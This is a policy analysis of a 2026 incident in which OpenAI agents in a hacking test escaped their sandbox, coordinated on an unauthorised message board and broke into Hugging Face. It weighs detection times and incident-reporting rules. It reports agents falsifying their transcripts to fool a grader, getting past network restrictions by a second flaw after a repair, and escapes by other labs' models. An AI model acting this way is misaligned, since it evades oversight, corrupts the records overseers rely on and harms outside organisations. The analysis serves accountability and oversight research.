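Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

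OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes what the team noticed in May, the alert of 19 July and the discovery of 20 July. It includes the alert of 27 June and the outage, but nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also outside their remit. They could therefore check what the agents did during the attack, but not how long the company took to notice.

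Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for most of the detection dates. Hugging Face can confirm the events of 20 July, because its staff took part in them. OpenAI also has little reason to invent the alert of 27 June, because the alert makes the company look worse. But nobody outside OpenAI has published a check on whether OpenAI's staff noticed anything before 26 May.

The transcripts of the agents' behaviour that Wijk and colleagues received had no times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the times. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. This is an example of the problem that Matias and Zhang warned about, in which a company relies on records that its own models may have altered.

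### How long detection took

The table shows how many days passed between four possible onsets and five possible moments of detection. A dash means the supposed detection came before the onset.

| Event counted as detection | Onset 20 April: first file | Onset 26 May: first internet access | Onset 8 July: renewed internet access | Onset 11 July: Hugging Face data taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices activity, about 26 May | About 36 | About 0 | – | – |
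| Alert of 27 June | 68 | 32 | – | – |
| Compromise found on 5 July | 76 | 40 | – | – |
| Alert of 19 July | 90 | 54 | 11 | 8 |
| Link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 91 | 55 | 12 | 9 |

Much of this spread comes from disagreement about what the failure was. If it was the break-in at Hugging Face, it began on 11 July and OpenAI detected it nine days later, on 20 July. The alert of 19 July is a weaker candidate for the detection date, because it concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems and nobody yet knew of a connection to Hugging Face. If the failure was that agents could get around OpenAI's network restrictions, it began by 26 May, and somebody at the company noticed almost immediately.

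One reason to treat these as two failures is that OpenAI repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, and the agents then used a different flaw. Another is that OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May with the July attack. But the failures are related, because the research model behind most of the attack had been trained while agents were using the message board and the unauthorised internet access. The fairest record would probably list the break-in separately, with a detection time of nine days, and state that the company had seen related behaviour since May. Without that statement, the record would make OpenAI look much more alert than it was.

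When a failure counts as detected also depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board. More than a week later, according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what this meant. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 22 days after the first alert. The monitoring tool had raised that alert within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access. The delay came because people did not recognise what the alert meant, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

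### Attribution, disclosure and repair

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, but it could not tell whose model was responsible. The simple timeline of onset, detection and correction does not include the attribution time, which is the time needed to find this out. Most of the relevant dates have no time of day, so the intervals can only be given as ranges.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
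| Hugging Face cuts off the agents → OpenAI makes the link | 6.4 to 7.4 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack → OpenAI makes the link | 3 to 5 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July → OpenAI makes the link | 12 to 36 hours |
| Hugging Face detects the attack → Hugging Face discloses it | 2 to 4 days |
| OpenAI makes the link → OpenAI discloses its role | Up to 2 days |
| Alert of 27 June → OpenAI discloses its role | 23 to 25 days |
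| Internal team notices activity in May → OpenAI discloses its role | About 56 days |

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly after the discovery on 20 July, but slowly if the interval starts with the first signs of trouble. Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that employees began to see signs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. That is consistent with the 19 July alert described in the technical report, or moves the first signs back by a day at most.

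Hugging Face contained the attack by cutting off the agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI, the responsible company, detected the break-in. A database that subtracted the detection date from the containment date would therefore show minus seven days. The attack was already fading by 13 July, as many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

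The date of correction is the hardest to establish. OpenAI's first repair lasted less than two days. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. After the second discovery, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family involved. It stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. Counting from 20 July, the correction time would be three, five or nine days, depending on which of these dates is used.

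But shutting down a model only contains the failure. OpenAI still had to change how it trains and monitors models so that the next one would not do the same thing, and its technical report describes much of this work as continuing. The correction time therefore could not yet be measured when OpenAI published the report.

### Whether California required a report

In the first days after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena concluded that the answer was "arguably" no. Nobody was physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the three categories that require harm, including loss of control. That leaves only the deception category, which has three elements.

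**Deception against the developer.** The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The METR and Redwood investigation later found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that some succeeded on a small scale. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the program they thought would grade their answers, not people at OpenAI. A lawyer for the company could argue that a grading program is neither a control nor monitoring. The better argument is probably that falsifying a transcript deceives anyone who relies on it, whatever the motive.

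**Outside a test designed to elicit the deception.** The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas ExploitGym measures hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena also think the breach arguably meets this element. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

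**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and escaped their developer's control, two of the kinds of behaviour in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's technical report calls their abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape." But Arnold and Llerena consider the breach too far removed from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in that definition, because it caused limited financial harm and no injuries. A reasonable official could decide this element either way.

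Cal OES decided that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later added that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The METR and Redwood report made the evidence of falsified transcripts public 16 days after the hearing. That evidence strengthens the case on the first element but adds little on the third, so it might not have changed Snow's answer.

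Mission Local also reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. Investigators with access to internal messages could check OpenAI's dates against them, which METR and Redwood could not do.

### What a California report would have contained

If the breach had qualified, OpenAI could have satisfied the law with something like this:

- Date of the incident: 11 July 2026.
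- Why it qualifies: a model used deceptive techniques against its developer.
- Description: during an internal test, AI agents gained unauthorised access to another company's servers.
- Internal use of a frontier model: yes.

Such a report would have given Cal OES less information than OpenAI's voluntary post of 21 July did. It would not have included the timing details that Arnold and Llerena wanted from OpenAI, such as how long the company took to detect the breach, how long it then took to stop it, and how soon it told the affected companies.

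An official could still have estimated the detection time from the filing date. A report filed on 21 July with an onset of 11 July would imply a detection time of 0 to 10 days under California's 15-day rule. Under New York's 72-hour rule, which is not yet in force, the range would be 7 to 10 days. Both ranges include the nine days that OpenAI actually took to discover the break-in. But OpenAI could also have defended 13 July as the date of the incident, since the intrusion was still going on that day. The longest possible detection time would then have been eight days, one day less than the actual time.

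The deadline would have been just as open to argument. Fifteen days from the discovery on 20 July is 4 August. But OpenAI could have claimed that it had until 10 September, by saying that it did not know of any deception until the outside investigators published their findings on 26 August. A regulator could have replied that OpenAI already held the transcripts, although the law does not specify whether holding the evidence counts as discovering the incident.

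### The breach under the EU rules

The EU rules fit this case better, and Bastians and Herbosch think those rules required OpenAI's report to the AI Office. The reporting duty for high-risk systems does not apply, because a research model in a hacking test is not a high-risk system. Whether OpenAI had to report depends instead on whether the breach was a serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

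It is doubtful that the breach meets the Act's own definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. It had to rebuild some of its servers but could keep using them afterwards. The only customer content the agents accessed was a set of solutions to hacking tests, according to extracts from Hugging Face's technical timeline posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It is therefore hard to argue that the breach infringed fundamental rights. However, the Code of Practice also counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and this was clearly one.

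The exclusion for testing before a model goes on the market may also matter. OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype, which powered about 95% of the agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released in July. The legal duty may therefore depend on the Sol agents, and on whether Sol was already on the EU market when they attacked.

The timing is clearer for a company following the Code than it is in California. The five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, so its first report would have been due on 25 July. If the incident was still unresolved, an update would have been due within four weeks, by 22 August.

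The due date of the final report is less clear. It would have been 11 September if the incident was resolved when Hugging Face cut off the agents, or 27 September if it was resolved when OpenAI shut down the last known version of the model. The Commission had no power to enforce these duties until August, so it could not have fined OpenAI in July for leaving anything out.

### How far the case applies to released systems

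The breach is only indirect evidence about step-by-step release because the models were in an internal test with safeguards off. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Public products also have users who complain, although OpenAI has far more activity to monitor on them. Because of these differences, nine days is not an estimate of how long OpenAI takes to notice a fault in ChatGPT.

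The events of early July resemble step-by-step release in one respect. OpenAI found a failure, made repairs and moved on to the next round of tests two days later. But agents reached the internet again about three hours after the first runs in the METR and Redwood dataset began. Finding the failure before the next round did not help much, because OpenAI had closed one route without changing the agents' tendency to look for others.

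### Other escapes from testing

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar failures. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). That is about one in 47,000 logs. The search is a small example of an audit that could reveal how many failures go unnoticed. Guru did not say in her opening remarks when the three cases had occurred, so those remarks don't show how long the failures took to detect.

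Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta confirmed a similar one in August, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google disclosed its own in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The Meta and Google disclosures came after KQED had warned in July that silence from other developers did not mean they had no such failures.

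These are dates of disclosure, and they reveal little about when the failures began. A chart of escapes by disclosure date would show a sudden cluster in the summer of 2026, partly because one company's announcement led others to check their records. OpenAI's own list may also have been incomplete. According to Mission Local, Reuters later tied the company to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of that incident from journalists months after it happened.

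## Who can see the reports

California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public might still have first heard of the May incident from journalists even if the law had required OpenAI to report it. New York also keeps reports confidential, and a general confidentiality rule covers reports in the EU. Both states must produce an annual summary of the incidents they have reviewed, but the summaries don't have to include information about timing. The EU AI Act doesn't require a summary.

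### California

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act, the state law that lets anyone request government documents. The exemption also covers companies' risk assessments of internal use and reports from whistleblowers. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify limits on public access. Their reason, given in the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is that disclosure "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." That is a good reason to withhold the description of an unrepaired flaw, but a much weaker one for withholding the dates of a failure that a company repaired a year ago.

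The exemption covers the reports but doesn't mention facts about them. If a journalist asked Cal OES for a log of filing dates, it is unclear whether the office could refuse under this exemption. It might still refuse under the Public Records Act's general exception, which applies when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The law permits this sharing but does not require it, although CalMatters reported in December 2025 that legislators and the Governor will receive the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed. Cal OES could therefore refuse a legislator who asked for the reports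 to find out how long companies take to notice failures.

Even other officials may have difficulty seeing some incident reports. Cal OES must restrict "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. This requirement comes right after a rule about risk assessments, so lawmakers may have meant only those, but the wording could also cover incident reports. If it does, the restriction would apply to reports of failures like the deceptive model in the earlier example, which a developer was using to write its own software.

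The public's main source will be an annual report of "anonymized and aggregated information," which Cal OES must produce from 1 January 2027. Each edition covers the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous one. Suppose the developer of the deceptive model files its report on 14 June 2028. If Cal OES reviews the case that year, the case belongs in the annual report due on 1 January 2029, 201 days after filing. If Cal OES reviews it the following year, it belongs in the next edition, 566 days after filing. Either edition might include the case only as part of a total.

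Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits it from publishing. It does not have to explain what it left out, so if it reports four incidents, readers may not know whether there were only four. But both states require developers to describe and justify each redaction in the safety documents they publish, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) shows for New York.

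No annual report seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In August the state's online register of agency reports (Legislative Data Center's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) gave the due date as 1 January 2027 and showed nothing filed. Cal OES's own list, *Reports to the Legislature*, had no such report either. SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the report to the Legislature and the Governor but does not specifically require the office to publish it. The public should still be able to find it, because the register covers reports that agencies send to the Legislature under the same procedure.

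It may also be late. Cal OES still had 23 reviews of past disasters in progress, some dating back to 2017, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. A legislator quoted by the news site LAist complained that the review of the 2018 Camp Fire came out ten months after the Los Angeles wildfires started. Those reviews involve far more work than a short table of AI incidents, so their delays are only weak evidence that this one will be late.

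Cal OES has apparently not published a count of the reports it has received, but other officials have given rough numbers of incidents. In November 2026, the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments. Two days earlier, the state had sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told the attorney general's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). SB 53 probably did not require reports of most of these episodes, since nobody seems to have been hurt.

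The lawsuit could reveal more about timing than the incident reports will. Huo (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The dates when staff noticed earlier warnings would be relevant evidence for that claim. But the state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. If so, even an investigator with subpoenas has had trouble getting the basic facts.

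### New York

New York exempts incident reports and risk assessments from its Freedom of Information Law. The amended *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets DIGIT share reports with other government bodies and directs it to consider sending them to the attorney general. Reports remain exempt after DIGIT shares them.

California's law is less clear about copies held by the Legislature or federal agencies. It exempts the reports only from the Public Records Act, and separate laws cover those bodies' records. Those laws have their own exemptions, so the copies would not automatically become public, but someone could argue for their release on different grounds.

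DIGIT's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028, a year after companies have to start reporting. Like California's, it must contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed, and must omit the same kinds of sensitive information. DIGIT must also include any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could easily include detection times. The report goes to the Governor and legislative leaders. The section does not require DIGIT to put the report online, but does not exempt it from records requests, so anyone could presumably ask for a copy.

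DIGIT's power to make rules may also extend to publication. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements." DIGIT could try to use this power to make developers publish a few dates after they finish a repair. The exemption for incident reports only limits what people can demand from the state. It does not forbid a company to publish facts about its own failures, although a developer might object that such a rule defeats the exemption.

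### The European Union

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national regulators and everyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It particularly protects trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security. Article 55 applies the same rule to everything that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk send to the AI Office under that article, including incident reports.

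Officials can still share reports with each other, as when national regulators notify the Commission of serious incidents, and can warn the public about a danger. Extra limits apply to information about some high-risk systems used by police, border and asylum authorities. If disclosing this information would endanger public or national security, an authority that received it in confidence must first consult the authority that supplied it and the organisation using the system.

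In the invented hiring case, the public learned of the failure on 15 September, when the national regulator published a summary. Article 73 did not require the regulator to publish one. If it hadn't, a researcher could have asked for the report, but whether they received it would have depended on that country's freedom of information law.

A researcher could request reports held by the Commission, including its AI Office, under the EU's access-to-documents regulation (Regulation 1049/2001). Anyone who lives in the EU can apply, and the Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. It can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must refuse if release would harm public security, whatever the public interest in disclosure.

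The regulation also requires the Commission to release the rest of a document when only part of it needs protection. A researcher could therefore ask for only the start and end dates, and the company could keep its technical description secret. The Commission might reply that the whole file belongs to an open investigation. EU courts have let it presume, without examining each document, that some kinds of investigation files are confidential. It is unclear whether they would extend this presumption to AI incident reports.

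The Act does not require anyone to publish incident statistics. The Commission must publish evaluations of the Act but does not have to include the number of incidents or how long they lasted. The Code of Practice calls for companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but this does not cover incident reports.

| | California | New York | EU |
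|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public obtain a report on request? | No, exempt from the Public Records Act | No, exempt from the Freedom of Information Law | Possibly, but officials have several grounds for refusing |
| Who else in government may receive it? | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies | The Commission and national regulators |
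| Required statistics | Annual summary from 1 January 2027 | Annual summary from 1 January 2028 | None |
| Must the statistics cover timing? | No | No | No statistics required |

### Reasons for secrecy and for release

One reason to keep reports secret is that companies may write more openly when competitors, journalists and the lawyers of injured people cannot read them. This matters even though companies have to file, because the most useful dates are largely voluntary. California does not require the developer of the deceptive model to report that an engineer found the false log entries on 22 May, and the developer is less likely to volunteer this if it expects to see the date in a newspaper. If every report were published in full, hardly any might include detection dates.

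Keeping incident reports from the public has a limited effect on candour, though. California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53 and can pass the reports to other officials, so a company still has to assume that the state's lawyers will read what it writes.

The security argument for keeping reports confidential is strongest while a flaw is unfixed. A report explaining how agents got around a network restriction could help an attacker until every company using the same software has fixed the flaw. The concern about trade secrets lasts longer, because a description of how a model deceived its developer may also describe how that developer trains and monitors its models. Neither concern applies much to data on timing, since an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that an unnamed company took 31 to 90 days to notice a failure.

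The expert group whose work shaped SB 53 recommended "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability," according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Officials could use confidential reports for that purpose, but nobody outside government could check their conclusions.

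Outsiders can also catch mistakes. Researchers could compare OpenAI's dates for the July breach with Hugging Face's because both companies had published them. If OpenAI had given its dates only to Cal OES, Hugging Face would not have known whether there was anything to correct. Companies are unlikely to publish regularly enough for this check if publication is voluntary. A Stanford group that tracks AI transparency studied 13 companies and found that only three regularly report incidents, according to CalMatters.

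Most arguments for secrecy concern the text of the reports, but measuring how fast failures are detected and corrected requires only a few numbers from them. Officials could keep every report confidential and still publish a useful table based on those numbers.

### What a useful summary would contain

A yearly total would not be enough. In both of these invented years, Cal OES reviews six incidents:

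| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Published total | 6 | 6 |
| Unpublished detection times, in days | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 14 | 40, 75, 120, 180, 240, 365 |
| Median detection time | 4 days | 150 days |

Companies noticed every failure within two weeks in Year A, but none within a month in Year B. If Cal OES published only the total, the two annual reports would look the same. Dividing the six incidents among the law's four categories would not show the difference, because the categories are not based on how quickly failures were noticed.

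Publishing the average would reveal something about timing, but with few cases it could also expose a company. Suppose three companies each report one failure, with detection times of 9, 21 and 180 days, and Cal OES publishes the average of 70 days. The first company has already described its failure on its website. The second company knows its own figure, so it can work out the third:

3 × 70 − 9 − 21 = 180 days.

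If the second company also publishes its figure, anyone can do this calculation and might then guess whose failure it was, because few companies train frontier models. As of January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. There are probably more now, but removing company names will still do little to hide which one was responsible.

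Counts by time band reveal less about each case and more about the whole group. This invented summary covers 12 failures:

| Length of time | Onset to detection | Detection to correction, finished | Detection so far, still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 days | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 to 30 days | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 31 to 90 days | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| More than 90 days | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Unknown | 1 | 0 | 0 |
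| Total | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The median detection time is between 8 and 30 days, however long the unknown case took to detect. At least four of the 12 failures went unnoticed for more than a month. A developer planning to release a new model every six weeks would have reason to worry about such delays.

Companies corrected five of the 12 cases within 30 days, or 42%. Five of the others are still open after more than 30 days. The median correction time is therefore more than 30 days. Counting only the seven finished cases would raise the share corrected within 30 days to 71% and put the median between 8 and 30 days.

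Cal OES would also have to give the date it closed the table, group the failures by the year they began, and update the older years as slow cases arrive. Otherwise the latest year could look better than it was, because its slowest cases would not be in the table yet (right truncation). Cal OES should state how many cases it withheld.

With only a few failures a year, even time bands can reveal roughly how long a particular company took. If the three companies in the earlier example appeared in such a table, the second could still tell that the third had taken more than 90 days. Hiding small counts, as statistical agencies often do, might leave the table almost empty. Cal OES could use wider bands or combine several years, but if it combines years, anyone can subtract last year's table from this year's and see where the new cases fall. Some loss of anonymity seems unavoidable if the public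 is to learn anything about timing from so few companies.

SB 53 already allows Cal OES to publish a table like this, since counts by time band are anonymised and aggregated. Getting the dates of detection and correction is harder. Until companies have to supply them, Cal OES could use records it already has to calculate the time from the stated date of each incident to the filing of the report, and publish those times in bands. If the stated date is when the incident began, each time is an upper limit on how long detection took.

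## Timing figures from mandatory reports in other industries

Washington State already makes public much of the same information about data breaches that Cal OES could publish about AI failures. Organisations that expose residents' personal data must tell the state's attorney general when the breach began and when they discovered it, which the state publishes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also releases individual reports of medical-device failures, which researchers have used to measure how late manufacturers file. These mandatory reports provide better figures for detection and filing than for repair.

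### Data breaches in Washington State

A business or public agency must notify Washington State's attorney general within 30 days of discovering a breach that exposes the personal information of more than 500 state residents. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, the notice must give the dates of the breach and its discovery, if known, and summarise the steps taken to contain the breach. The organisation must later send any required information it didn't have when the notice was due. None of the three AI laws requires a discovery date, and California and New York let the company decide whether to send updates.

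The office publishes the notices, listed by organisation, on a page called *Data breach notifications*. It also compiles them into a public dataset, *Data Breach Notifications Affecting Washington Residents* (2024), which the state last modified in September 2026. One copy of the dataset has 1,285 rows and 25 columns. Four columns contain the dates when the breach started, when it ended, when the organisation became aware of it and when the organisation submitted the notice. Several others contain the number of days between those dates.

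An invented breach shows what the columns can measure. A hacker breaks into a clinic's server on 1 March 2028, copies patient records for nine days and leaves on 10 March. The clinic discovers this on 20 April, closes the security hole on 30 April and notifies the attorney general on 15 May. Judging by the column names, the dataset would contain these intervals:

| Interval | Dates used | Days |
|---|---|---|
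| Time to identify the breach | 1 March to 20 April | 50 |
| Exposure | 1 March to 10 March | 9 |
| End of the breach to discovery | 10 March to 20 April | 41 |
| Discovery to notification | 20 April to 15 May | 25 |

The time to identify the breach is the detection time, and the time from discovery to notification is the reporting delay. Both come directly from dates in the notice, so nobody has to infer them from a legal deadline. The dataset also marks whether a breach was still in progress when the organisation discovered it. This prevents negative correction times, which could otherwise arise in cases like the stolen model weights, where the theft ended long before anyone noticed it.

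Correction time is harder to find. The Attorney General's Office defines containment as the number of days between discovering a breach and restoring the integrity of the data system, which is closer to correction than to containment as those terms are used for AI failures. By that definition the clinic took 10 days, until 30 April. But that date is not one of the four in the dataset, and the law requires only a summary of the containment steps, without saying that the clinic must date them. The end date of the breach is no substitute, because the breach ended 41 days before the clinic knew about it. The dataset has a column for days to contain a breach, but it is unclear what the number would mean in cases like this one.

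### What the breach figures show

The Washington State Attorney General's Office defines a data breach's life cycle as the time to identify the breach plus the time to contain it. The average rose from 139 days in 2018 to 277 in 2019, according to an extract from the *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report*. The office attributed most of the increase to organisations taking longer to discover breaches.

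AI incident reports would need to produce figures like these, but the figures don't establish that organisations became half as vigilant in a year. One reason is that the law did not require organisations to give the dates of the breach and its discovery, if known, until 1 March 2020, so the earlier averages depend on which organisations chose to include them. If more of the slow ones gave their dates in 2019, the average would have risen even if detection had not changed.

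The numbers were also small. The Washington State Attorney General's Office (2018) received 51 notices in the year to July 2018, and the total grew by nearly 20% in the following year, to about 60. With so few cases, a handful of very long breaches can move the average a long way. Suppose 60 breaches have an average life cycle of 139 days. Several organisations then install better monitoring and find five more intrusions, each of which has lasted three years. The new average is

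(60 × 139 + 5 × 1,095) / 65 ≈ 213 days.

That accounts for more than half of the increase in Washington's average, even though no organisation in the example got worse at noticing intruders. The same could happen if an AI company searched its old records, as Anthropic did in 2026, and a regulator added the resulting cases to its average. The search could then make the company seem less vigilant.

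Changes in the type of attack also affect the figures. Ransomware locks an organisation's files and demands payment, so the victim usually finds out quickly, though a commentary accompanying the extract from the 2019 report notes both this and that such attacks may take longer to resolve. Ransomware caused 150 of the 280 breaches that organisations reported in 2021, or 54%, but only 66 of 178 in 2023, or 37%. If organisations always noticed ransomware after 10 days and everything else after 200, the fall in ransomware's share alone would have raised the average detection time from 98 days to 130. In the latest annual report, which KIRO 7's *Data breaches hit Washington 197 times in latest attorney general report* (2026) summarises, ransomware caused 86 of 197 breaches, or 44%.

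Several notices can also come from the same failure. The number of notices rose from 60 in 2020 to 280 in 2021. The Washington State Attorney General's Office (2021) suggested several causes, including the new law, which covered more kinds of breach, and attacks on Blackbaud and Accellion, two data-processing companies that each served hundreds of organisations. When hackers break into such a supplier, many of its customers may have to send notices about the same attack. An analyst comparing detection times before and after 2020 would therefore be comparing different sets of cases, some of them counted many times.

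AI failures could produce the same duplication in Europe. If twenty companies build hiring tools on one faulty model, each may have to report the discrimination its own tool causes. The dates when the companies became aware of the fault would show how news of it spread, but would be poor evidence of how quickly each company would have detected it independently.

### Revised figures and late notices

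The office explains in its *2024 Data Breach Report* (2024) that organisations often send incomplete notices and update them months later, and it calls the published statistics estimates. The report covers notices received up to 23 July 2024, based on what the office knew on 1 October, ten weeks later. Of 217 notices about cyberattacks, six did not contain enough information to identify the method of attack.

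The office has revised some of its totals after receiving later information. It first calculated that breaches in 2023 had affected 4.06 million residents, and a year later raised this to 4.52 million, an increase of 11%. Its count of notices for 2021 rose from 280 to 286. These revisions changed counts of people and breaches rather than the length of breaches, but the same updates could also add or change dates, which someone using only the first annual figures would miss. The office also says a standard online form, introduced in 2021, has made notices more accurate and complete.

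Some organisations report late. The ride-sharing company Uber took about 372 days, against a limit of 45, to report a breach that exposed the names and licence numbers of nearly 13,000 drivers in Washington. After the attorney general sued, Uber agreed to pay the state $5.79 million, more than five times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's AI law. Large penalties are therefore possible in reporting cases, at least when thousands of identifiable people have been affected.

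The Uber case also shows the value of a discovery date. An analyst who had only the date of the notice and assumed that Uber had met the deadline would have placed the discovery at least 327 days too late. The analyst would then have counted nearly a year of delay in reporting as delay in detection.

In 2024 the office recommended cutting the deadline from 30 days to three so that residents could protect themselves sooner. The shorter deadline would probably make first reports less reliable about when a failure began, as with New York's 72-hour rule for AI incidents, but Washington's required updates would limit the loss of accuracy.

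### Medical-device reports to the FDA

Medical device manufacturers send the FDA far more reports than any AI regulator is likely to receive. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, examined initial reports from September 2019 to December 2022 in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public FDA database.

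The headline figures from this study vary because many reports lacked usable dates. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* gives the share of all reports that were late as 13.6%. The 16% mentioned earlier is the share among reports with usable dates. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) gives a combined share of nearly 30% for late reports and those with missing or invalid dates. Subtracting the 13.6% that were late leaves 15% or 16% with missing or invalid dates.

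Because of those missing dates, the share of all reports filed late could be anywhere from 13.6%, if every report without a usable date arrived on time, to nearly 30%, if all of them were late. The data don't show where in this range the true rate lies. A manufacturer that files late has a motive to omit the date, but dates may also be missing because of clerical error. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) quotes the more careful description that nearly a third of reports were "not demonstrably submitted to the FDA within the regulatory deadline."

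The study measures reporting delay and provides no direct evidence about how long defects take to detect or repair. Suppose an infusion pump leaves the factory with a faulty valve in January and first fails in June. The hospital tells the manufacturer on 10 July, and the manufacturer reports to the FDA on 20 September. The study would count the 72 days from 10 July to 20 September and classify the report as 42 days late under the 30-day rule. It would not count the six months before July, when the defect existed but the manufacturer didn't know about it.

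Even so, the device rules avoid a major fault of the AI laws, whose harm requirements exclude many failures that someone caught in time. Of the 4.4 million device reports, 13,587 concerned deaths, 1.55 million concerned injuries, and 2.87 million, almost two thirds, concerned malfunctions that manufacturers did not classify as an injury or death. If the FDA had required reports only when a patient died, the database would have had 0.3% as many entries and contained few of the faults that were caught in time.

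The FDA may not learn of every failure, even when it receives many reports. In an editorial published with the study and quoted by BMJ Group, other researchers describe the limits of passive surveillance, which depends on people sending in reports, and call for active surveillance using data from routine medical care. Hospital records can show that patients with one implant return for surgery unusually often, even if nobody has blamed the implant. Audits could similarly find failures in AI systems that nobody has reported.

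### What made measurement possible

Analysts needed discovery dates to separate slow detection from slow reporting in Washington and to identify late filing by device manufacturers. Requiring a date does not ensure that everyone supplies it, as the unusable FDA dates show, but officials can count the blanks in a required field and ask about them. If a form has no field for the date, nobody can tell whether a company knew it.

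Access to individual cases mattered as much. A single average for the whole device industry would have hidden the three manufacturers behind about half of the late reports and made lateness look common across the industry. With the separate reports, researchers could find this concentration, exclude invalid dates and state how many there were. The lead researcher also published *Data and Code for "Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers"* (Everhart, 2025), which contains what others need to reproduce the study's figures, so a critic can change an assumption and see how the figures change.

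In Washington, outsiders can also compare the dataset with the original notices. If a detection time looks unlikely, a journalist can open the notice to check whether the organisation misstated a date or the office copied it wrongly. Outsiders could not make either check with a table of anonymous totals, like the one California's law allows.

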